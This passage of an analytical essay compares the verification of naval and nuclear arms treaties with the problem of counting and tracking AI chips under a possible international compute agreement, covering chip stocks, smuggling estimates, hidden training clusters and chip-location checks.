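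Japan next demanded a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for all three large navies. In December 1934 Saito, its ambassador in Washington, gave notice that Japan would leave the 1922 treaty. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he rejected the ratio system and denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". By then, Japanese designers had begun work on Yamato, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. Hull, the American secretary of state, replied that countries with different defensive needs could have equal security without equal fleets. He also pointed out, in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, that the treaty would remain in force for another two years. The Japanese delegates walked out of the next London conference in January 1936.

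The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan and Italy (reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). It dropped fleet totals and limited only single ships, which left the parties with fewer limits than at any time since 1922, but it required them to disclose more than ever before. Each party had to send the others its annual building programme and then, at least four months before laying a keel, the ship's designed speed, horsepower, guns and torpedo tubes.

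### Whether the treaty penalised those who kept it

The case that the Washington Treaty worked rests mainly on battleships. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States, Britain and Japan gave up nearly 1.8 million tons of capital ships, built, unfinished or planned. Japan completed no new battleship for 15 years. Costlow objects that the treaty merely ratified what the three governments had already decided. Congress was cutting the naval budget, Britain was planning for ten years without a major war, and Katō Tomosaburō saw no way for Japan to afford the fleet he had designed. This objection has considerable merit, but Costlow also quotes Japanese naval leaders who accepted the lower ratio because they expected a much more intense building race if the conference failed. The treaty probably made restraint safe for governments that already wanted it. It did less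 to restrain ships outside the categories it limited, and Arms Control Wonk calls the building holiday a fiction because competition moved to cruisers and submarines.

Some arguments about AI now draw the opposite lesson. In May 2026, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* urged the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It argued that when Japan withdrew in 1934 and "began unrestricted construction", the other powers found that they had organised their navies around limits their adversary no longer recognised. But Japan only gave notice in 1934. It remained bound until the end of 1936 and laid Yamato's keel in 1937, when the old tonnage limits no longer bound the United States either. Britain did suffer one penalty of the kind R Street describes. The 1936 treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches unless Japan or Italy failed to accept that limit by April 1937.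 Britain could not wait for the deadline and armed its next five battleships with 14-inch guns, while the United States waited and fitted 16-inch guns.

But the compliant powers were weak mostly because they had chosen not to build all the ships the treaty allowed. In 1936 Japan had used 79,000 tons of its 81,000-ton carrier allowance, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own limit. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, later blamed Congress and the president rather than the treaty. He was defending his own work, but the figures support his claim. Costlow suggests that the treaties contributed indirectly, because legislators who expected more of them saw no point in paying for ships they might soon have to scrap. That is plausible, but the effect is hard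 to separate from that of the period's pacifism and thrift, which predated the treaty.

This happened mainly because Japan's government was unwilling to resist its admirals, and the American and British governments were unwilling to build once the treaty was plainly ending. Miscounting played very little part. Some tonnage and the torpedo went undetected, and the torpedo killed people, but Japan deceived nobody about how many battleships or carriers it had, or about its wish to leave the treaty, which it announced two years ahead as required. In 1941 accurate numbers even made matters worse. Costlow quotes a Japanese government calculation from that September that the growing American navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. Japan could see that its position was about to get worse, and attacked in December.

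R Street attributes the naval failure to the difficulty of verification and the ease of defection. Difficulty of verification fits its other example, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, much better than it fits Japan. R Street also asserts that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because no count of a model's parameters tracks what the model can do. However, few proposals would count parameters, and a stock of chips is a fairly close equivalent of tonnage, though both measures leave out a lot. R Street's worry about defection is stronger for AI, because a training run is much quicker than shipbuilding, and the battleship Yamato entered service seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty.

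## Counting missiles and warheads

Navies could misstate a battleship's weight because no foreign inspector came aboard to check. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem from 1969, when they began discussing limits on long-range nuclear weapons. Over the next four decades, the two sides moved from counting launchers to counting warheads, and eventually let inspectors onto each other's missile bases.

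| | What it counted | Main limits | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT I** (1972) | Launchers | A freeze on silos, at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet; up to 710 and 950 submarine tubes | None |
| **SALT II** (1979, never ratified) | Launchers, with lower limits for multi-warhead missiles | 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250; 1,200 launchers for multi-warhead missiles | None |
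| **START I** (1991) | Warheads attributed to each type of missile or bomber | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | 28 a year |
| **New START** (2010) | Warheads actually on deployed missiles, plus one per bomber | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 18 a year |

### Why a launcher count stopped working

SALT I counted launchers, which satellites could photograph. A silo takes months to dig and can't be moved. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that national technical means, such as satellites, were the only authorised checks because the Soviets feared inspectors would spy. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

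The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. By the middle of the decade its 1,000 Minuteman silos held 450 missiles with one warhead and 550 with three, a total of 2,100 warheads. It was also fitting 496 submarine tubes with Poseidon missiles, which typically carried ten warheads each. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s. Each side could therefore count the other's launchers perfectly and still know little about how many targets they could destroy.

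Multiple warheads also made the race more dangerous. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles for each silo, but one missile with ten warheads can destroy five silos. When both sides have such missiles in silos, each has a reason to fire first. In the 1970s, the superpowers had a limit that both could verify, but crisis stability got worse.

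A multi-warhead missile resembles a better training method because each adds capability without requiring more missiles or more computing power. But the missile's owner has to test it in flight, where rivals could track it by radar and intercept its radio signals, while an AI developer can test a new method indoors.

### Attributing warheads to missiles

SALT II used those flight tests. If a side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multi-warhead missile. A similar rule covered launchers. Near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the Soviet Union kept single-warhead missiles in silos that looked like those of its multi-warhead missiles. It accepted that all of these silos would count as multi-warhead launchers. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

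START I went further and assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. Under the text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a side could have 154 heavy missiles with 1,540 warheads, or ten each. A new type counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had released in a flight test. The negotiators foresaw that a missile might perform the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead without releasing one, so they counted every such manoeuvre as a warhead too.

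They also set a minimum warhead count for many new types of missile. An inspector would take 40% of the weight the missile could deliver, divide it by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, and round down. A missile that could deliver 2,000 kilograms, and whose lightest tested warhead weighed 150 kilograms, would count as carrying at least five warheads (800 ÷ 150 = 5.3), even if its owner said it carried one.

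Rules like these count the warheads a missile could carry, so they are hard to cheat but inaccurate whenever a side loads fewer. START I therefore let each side lower the counts for some existing missiles, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. If a side lowered the count by more than two per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one. Otherwise it could easily have broken out of the treaty's limits in a crisis by putting the warheads back.

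Attribution depended on monitoring flight tests, so the treaty banned jamming or encrypting a missile's test data, with 11 exceptions a year. Each side also declared how many weapons it had at each base. Baker points out that such a declaration is much easier to disprove than a national total, because a visit to a single base can show it is false. The same would apply to a declaration of AI chips by data centre. START I also continued the monitoring of missile plants that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had introduced, with teams of 30 foreign monitors living near the gates.

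### Counting the warheads themselves

By 2010 the United States and Russia had missiles carrying far fewer warheads than they could hold, so attribution overstated their forces. New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on deployed missiles. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.

Ten of the 18 yearly inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight at sites with only non-deployed weapons. At the bases, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), inspectors arrived at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts first opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the reentry vehicles, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. START I had allowed 28 inspections, but the Union of Concerned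 Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that one visit under New START could cover what had taken two under START I, and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect.

Inspecting ten randomly chosen missiles a year works because a useful violation has to involve a lot of missiles. Suppose a state with 400 missiles secretly puts two extra warheads on 40 of them, gaining 80 warheads, or about 5% of the limit. The chance that inspectors miss every overloaded missile is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the state runs a 65% risk of exposure in the first year for a gain that would hardly matter in a nuclear war. A single forbidden training run, however, might be the whole violation, and an inspector who sampled a few data centres could easily miss it.

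New START's rule for bombers was much less realistic. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles and a B-2 can carry 16 bombs. Consider a force of 40 B-52s and 20 B-2s, which is close to what the United States has had:

| How to count 60 bombers | 40 B-52s | 20 B-2s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons aboard on an ordinary day** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
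| **New START** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **START I** | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| **Full load** | 800 | 320 | 1,120 |

With 1,490 warheads on missiles as well, this force would be exactly at New START's limit of 1,550 but could deliver 2,610. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* objected that the treaty might not require any cut in deployed warheads. The previous agreement, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, set a range of 1,700 to 2,200, so a country already at the bottom of the range needed to remove only 150. The American count under that agreement also included weapons stored at bomber bases. A country with 300 such weapons and 60 bombers would see its total fall by 240 once each bomber counted as one warhead, even if it removed no weapons.

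The objection is correct as arithmetic. But no figure for bombers would have been accurate in every sense, because they no longer carried nuclear weapons day to day. Arms controllers had also long been willing to undercount bombers' weapons, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and so are poorly suited to a surprise attack. The rule did little harm because both sides knew what a bomber could carry. A rule that counted AI chips at a fraction of their computing power would be riskier if the parties did not know how quickly a rival could put the chips to full use.

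### Confirming that an object is a warhead

New START did not limit warheads in storage, though both countries had thousands. A warhead in its cone can be about as long as a person is tall, fits on a lorry, and gives off too little radiation for a satellite to detect. Its design is also among a state's most closely guarded secrets. In 1989 Soviet officials let American scientists hold a gamma-ray detector against the launch tube of a nuclear missile on the cruiser Slava. The detector easily picked up uranium and plutonium, but the same readings contained information about the material's composition.

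This hardly matters for deployed missiles, because an owner who wants to cheat will try to hide warheads. Inspectors could treat every cone-shaped object as a warhead and use a neutron detector to check any that the hosts said was not nuclear. If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, a state that wanted to cheat would instead hand over a convincing dummy and keep the real warhead, so inspectors would need proof that the object was genuine.

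One solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the object inside a sealed box, a simple computer compares the result with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on these devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway built one later. But the owner worries that the box might store secrets, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green. They can build several boxes together and take some apart at random, but both must trust that nobody has altered the one they use.

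In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors behind it. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another. Before the test, the owner secretly loads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 300. If the object is a genuine warhead, both detectors then read 1,000, whatever the warhead's design. If it is a dummy that lets 500 neutrons through to each, they read 1,200 and 800.

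The owner might load the detectors to suit the dummy instead. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the object and which on a reference warhead. If the owner has rigged one set for the dummy, it has a one-in-two chance of being used on the reference warhead and giving the wrong readings. An owner who cheats this way has about a 3% chance of going undetected through five rounds. The reference warhead has to be genuine. The inspector can get a genuine one by choosing a missile on active duty and using its warhead, since a state is unlikely to fill its deployed missiles with dummies.

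A team at Princeton demonstrated the zero-knowledge test in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, but no treaty has used it. Researchers have proposed comparable methods for AI workloads, where the secret to protect is how a developer trains a model. Neither an information barrier nor a zero-knowledge test can show that the owner has no other warheads elsewhere.

### What inspectors caught and what they missed

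Baker reviewed how well verification had worked in three areas: the American-Russian treaties, bans on nuclear tests, and the IAEA's inspections of countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In each area, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure. Across the intermediate-range treaty, START I and New START, Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation. In 2014, 26 years after the intermediate-range treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of violating it with a missile of a banned range. Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly how long the missile went unnoticed, so Baker only tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate.

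The IAEA's older system had a much worse record. Countries declared their nuclear sites and kept accounts of the material there, which inspectors checked by counting, weighing and sampling. This part worked, in that no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under these safeguards. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspections failed to reveal. Iraq's programme, which came close to producing a weapon, used buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Outsiders learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

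Negotiators had not designed the older system to find undeclared sites. According to experts Baker cites, some negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, some thought most states could not build one, and some believed no government would accept inspectors who could go anywhere. After Iraq, governments negotiated an Additional Protocol, which more than half of the countries concerned have adopted. It lets inspectors visit nearly any location, with some qualifications, and take dust samples. Enriching uranium releases distinctive particles, and under this protocol inspectors found man-made uranium at three sites that Iran had not declared.

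The IAEA still depends on intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. It is also often slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, it was still checking for undeclared material or activities in 60 of the 132 countries with a protocol.

Baker's finding of no known major failure is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because the strongest systems have faced few known attempts at serious cheating, and undetected violations would not appear in the record. Even catching three out of three attempts would not show that a system was reliable, since one with a 50% chance of catching each attempt would catch all three one time in eight. But states may have made few attempts because they expected to be caught. The evidence from Iraq and the other secret programmes is firmer, and it shows that states that cheated avoided the places where inspectors were counting.

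Baker expresses "qualified optimism" about agreements on AI training that needs large numbers of specialised chips. Secrecy, cost and lack of precedent are the main obstacles, but they would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame if two things happen first. Engineers must develop secure, affordable ways for inspectors to check what chips have done without exposing code or data. Governments should also set up a limited system early, with powers to expand, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. A rough calculation suggests that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. Baker considers algorithms and data harder to track than chips, which supports the claim that a race in computing power is easier to verify.

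The first of these conditions assumes that the hardest part of the problem has been solved. Missile inspectors had to count the warheads, and a soft cover hid other details. To verify a training run, an inspector has to establish what a chip has been computing, and Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no precedent for that. AI chips also don't shed detectable particles as nuclear material does. One advantage for verification is that very few companies can make the most advanced chips, whereas uranium comes from many places.

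Better methods have caused problems for nuclear accounting too. The IAEA assumes that a bomb needs 8 kilograms of plutonium, but critics cited by Baker say 1 to 4 kilograms would be enough. Modern centrifuges can also enrich uranium faster than the agency assumed when it decided how often to inspect. But these changes took decades, and a state without enough nuclear material can't build a bomb, no matter how skilled its designers are.

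### How New START ended

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Both governments then withheld most of the data they had been exchanging, but said they would stay within the limits. The United States could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but it had needed inspectors to check the number of warheads. Without them, the State Department could no longer certify that Russia had fewer than 1,550 deployed warheads, although it did not think Russia was far above that number.

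The counting worked until it broke down because of a war. The Moscow Treaty shows that governments can also keep a limit they can't verify. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which was due to expire before it did. Baker reports that American intelligence agencies did not expect to be able to verify Russian compliance after START I expired, but thought Russia would comply anyway because it could not afford a larger arsenal. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, called the treaty "domestic political theater", and its limits formally applied for a single day.

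Mutual vulnerability probably explains more of SALT I's success than satellites do. By 1972 each superpower could absorb an attack and still destroy the other. A few dozen hidden launchers would not have changed that, so imperfect monitoring was good enough. Satellites did shape what the treaty could limit, because they made it possible to limit launchers but not the warheads that both sides were multiplying. Being able to count weapons mattered most for START I, when both governments wanted to remove thousands of warheads and their generals needed evidence that the other side was doing the same. If a hidden lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, rivals would not have the margin for error that the superpowers had under SALT I.

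New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits during negotiations, but Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not holding talks and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Three weeks later Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no basis for resuming them (Mironov,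 *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, 2026).

On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have several thousand each, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026). This is a dispute about ratios, like Japan's complaint about battleships, and more accurate counting would not settle it. The Arms Control Association suggests that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially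 long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to them. Satellites could check much of the freeze, but checking the promise about warheads would require inspectors to return to the missile bases.

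## Counting AI chips and finding hidden ones

An agreement to limit computing power would need an inventory of chips, much as the missile treaties needed lists of silos and submarines. Checking what the declared chips compute is a separate task, and it only helps if nearly all the chips are on the list, because a state that wanted to cheat would use unlisted chips, as Iraq used undeclared nuclear sites.

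### Why chips can be counted

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Fewer than 20 factories fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). An inspector could roughly estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Five firms (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

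Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so honest declarations from these five companies would cover most of it. Much of this hardware sits in very large buildings. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. The world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

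### The world stock in 2026

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on whether buyers take two quarters or one to install them. The stock tripled during 2025 and has grown a little more slowly since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate holds, the total will pass 50 million around the end of 2026.

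According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, 72% of this computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which uses sales records, gives a lower figure for China. It reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggling adds perhaps three percentage points, and the remaining gap probably reflects differences in method and coverage.

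Nobody outside the companies has counted the chips. Epoch AI infers sales from revenue, prices, company statements and press reports, and for most of its figures the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. It is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipments, and least confident about Amazon. It doesn't explicitly account for retired chips. Converting everything into H100-equivalents adds some error because the conversion compares rated peak speeds.

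China is harder to measure. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because little information about them is public. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Even this small share of world production could amount to hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, made in factories that foreign inspectors can't enter.

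### Smuggled chips and borderline ones

The United States has been trying to keep advanced chips out of China since October 2022, so smuggling gives some idea of how well outsiders can keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock and a third of China's computing power.

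Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first method started with allegations in court cases and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up by assuming that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gave 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but the detection rate is partly based on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. An earlier estimate of 452,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk falls well within Epoch AI's range, but this is weaker support than it seems because both estimates build on the same 2024 work by the Center for a New American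 Security, an American think tank.

One of the largest cases began when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at sites belonging to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's network of owners may have ties to China. Mismatched trade statistics are another clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

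There was no registry of chips, so this smuggling doesn't show that one would fail. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* complains that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without rules that make sellers identify their customers. But the smugglers were mostly private dealers moving goods through countries that publish trade data, whereas a government hiding its own chips would also control the customs records.

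An inventory also needs a definition of an AI chip. American export rules look at a chip's total performance, its performance density, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. Regulators had to tighten the first version within a year. Nvidia then designed a chip called the H20 to comply with the rules, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before Washington restricted it too. Navies had similarly designed cruisers around the 10,000-ton limit. Gaming graphics cards are another difficulty, since a developer might one day pool large numbers of them for training, as cryptocurrency miners did to mine. A registry that covered these cards would have to track millions of people's home computers. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or spies would notice a large attempt to pool them.

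### How small a hidden cluster could matter

Before negotiators can say whether an inventory is good enough, they need a detection standard, meaning the smallest hidden stock that inspectors should be able to find and how quickly they should find it. Nuclear inspectors have one in their figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium. Suppose that an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 can do this much in a year:

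10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10²² FLOP

Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 8,000 chips. A cheat who wanted to finish sooner would need more. The table below uses Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 5,000 H100s in a data centre draw about 6 megawatts.

| Time to finish the run | H100s needed | Share of 20 million | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 month** | 95,000 | 0.5% | 114 MW |
| **3 months** | 32,000 | 0.16% | 38 MW |
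| **1 year** | 8,000 | 0.04% | 10 MW |
| **2 years** | 4,000 | 0.02% | 5 MW |

The cluster that takes a year would use one in every 2,500 chips in the stock at the end of 2025, and fewer than one in 6,000 once the stock passes 50 million. The uncertainty in the estimates is far larger. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 160 such clusters. The number of chips buyers had installed by the end of 2025 is uncertain by another 4 million, enough for 500 clusters. Public estimates are useful for comparing national totals, but they can't rule out even several dozen hidden runs of this size.

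The actual number of chips could be even smaller. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so about 3,500 of them would be enough. Training in a less precise number format, which the chips handle about twice as fast, would roughly halve that number. Better methods also reduce the size of the cluster needed to reach a given level of capability.

Whether 8,000 hidden chips would matter depends on what the agreement is for. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Using all of them at the same 40%, it could have completed the whole run in under two days. If two governments only want to stop each other from getting far ahead, a hidden cluster that needs a year for the same run is close to irrelevant. They could set the standard for detection at something like a million chips, which public estimates already come close to meeting. But if they believe that any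 model above the limit is dangerous, whoever trains it, they need to be able to find a cluster of 8,000 chips.

### Searching for data centres or following chips

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to find unauthorised data centres or training runs, and group the methods by what they require from other governments or chip makers.

| What the methods require | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
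| **Nothing from the suspected state** | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | They work best on large sites and large purchases |
| **Permission to enter** | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The suspected state can refuse or restrict access |
| **Agreed changes to hardware** | Location tracking; chips that report forbidden uses | Chips already sold don't have them |

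For each method they give a precedent and a way a determined state might defeat it. Economists, for example, have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to see whether officials were exaggerating. Similarly, a verifier who knew how much power a data centre received could roughly estimate how much computation it performed.

No single method is foolproof, so Wasil and colleagues suggest combining several so that each covers gaps in the others. That works only if the methods tend to fail in different circumstances. Visible construction, waste heat and electricity use all increase with the size of a site, so a site small enough to escape detection by one is quite likely to escape the others. Insiders are a more independent source, because even a small cluster needs people to run it. American securities regulators have shown that rewards can bring insiders forward. After three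 whistleblowers revealed in 2016 that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, the bank paid $415 million to settle the case and the whistleblowers received $83 million. But an engineer in a secret state programme would take a greater risk by reporting it than a bank employee does by reporting fraud.

Satellite and power data would probably reveal the 95,000-chip cluster in the earlier table, which would need 114 megawatts. The 10-megawatt one would be much harder to pick out. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and in 2024 more than four-fifths of the power used by data centres went to something other than AI. They think searching for buildings may be effective if the verifier only needs to find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. But developers can already spread a training run over several data centres,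 as Google did with Gemini. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could together do the work of one with 100,000, and even if this cost 30% more, a state could afford it. Each site would draw as much power as about 5,500 American homes.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend that verifiers concentrate on tracking the chips themselves, from the factory onwards. Small sites are hard to find, and they also point out that data centres hold much that an AI agreement would not regulate, including governments' classified networks. Inspectors who wanted to enter every building above a certain size would face resistance over places with no AI chips in them. Chips, by contrast, come from a few factories.

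This is convincing for chips not yet made but weaker for existing ones, because tens of millions were sold without any central record of where they went. Scher and Thiergart admit that a lost chip would be hard to find, since from a distance it looks like any other computer part. If total computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a registry of only new chips would cover about 60% of it after one year and 85% after two. But the older chips would still work for several more years, and the example needs only 8,000 of them. Scher and Thiergart would also keep watching for large data centres, which costs little and might catch a careless cheat.

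### A registry and how to check it

The simplest registry would need no new technology. Each government would declare where its AI chips were and who owned them, and update the record whenever a chip moved or changed hands. Every chip would need an identifier that inspectors could compare with the list. Factory records would provide an independent check on the total:

chips made = chips on the register + chips scrapped + chips missing

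Inspectors would then visit declared sites and look for a random sample of chips. Cameras could watch the racks between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest housing chips in fewer places, whoever owns them, so there are fewer sites to watch.

Sampling would require surprisingly few checks. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 8,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 registered chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.992³⁰⁰, or about 91%. They would need fewer than 6,000 checks for a similar chance if 8,000 chips were missing from a world register of 20 million.

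However, this assumes the register is otherwise almost perfect. Technicians replace broken chips and move servers, and clerks make mistakes. If 1% of the entries in the country's register were wrong for innocent reasons, inspectors would expect to fail to find about three chips in a sample of 300. If the 8,000 chips were gone too, they would fail to find five or six, which could easily happen by chance. In a world register, a 1% error rate would come to 200,000 chips. To rely on sampling, the parties would need far more accurate records than that and quick ways to explain each discrepancy. Sampling the register also wouldn't detect chips that had never been on it.

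Location checks could reduce the need for visits. In the most discussed version, a server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip can seem further away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't seem closer. The test could show that a chip was still in Texas and not in Shanghai, but it couldn't identify the building, which is an advantage for a government worried about revealing its bases.

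The scheme depends on keeping each chip's key secret, because anyone who copied the key could have another machine answer in that chip's place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from a capable government that had the chip. In 2024 they expected better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop. A separate security processor, sealed with the chip in a case that would destroy it if anyone tampered with the case, might take one or two years to develop, plus another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Inspectors would also have to decide how to interpret a chip that stops answering, since it may be hidden, broken or unplugged.

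### American chip-security legislation

Two years later, American legislators and chip makers were still arguing about whether location checks were practical. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether anyone had diverted them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, however, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.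 Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs some caution. Even if it is accurate, tracking chips that a government is trying to hide is harder than tracking chips that dealers smuggle.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the bill's main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, and could choose between several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that an audit on a predictable date gives the owner time to move chips in or out. The objection is sound, because random sampling is of little use if the owner knows when the inspectors are coming. In early December 2026, legislators were considering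 this bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence act, with a final text due that month.

The bill covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, but not chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. It could help the US government find Nvidia chips that have gone missing in Malaysia, but it would give the Chinese government no way to count the chips in the United States.

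## Checking how much computation declared chips perform

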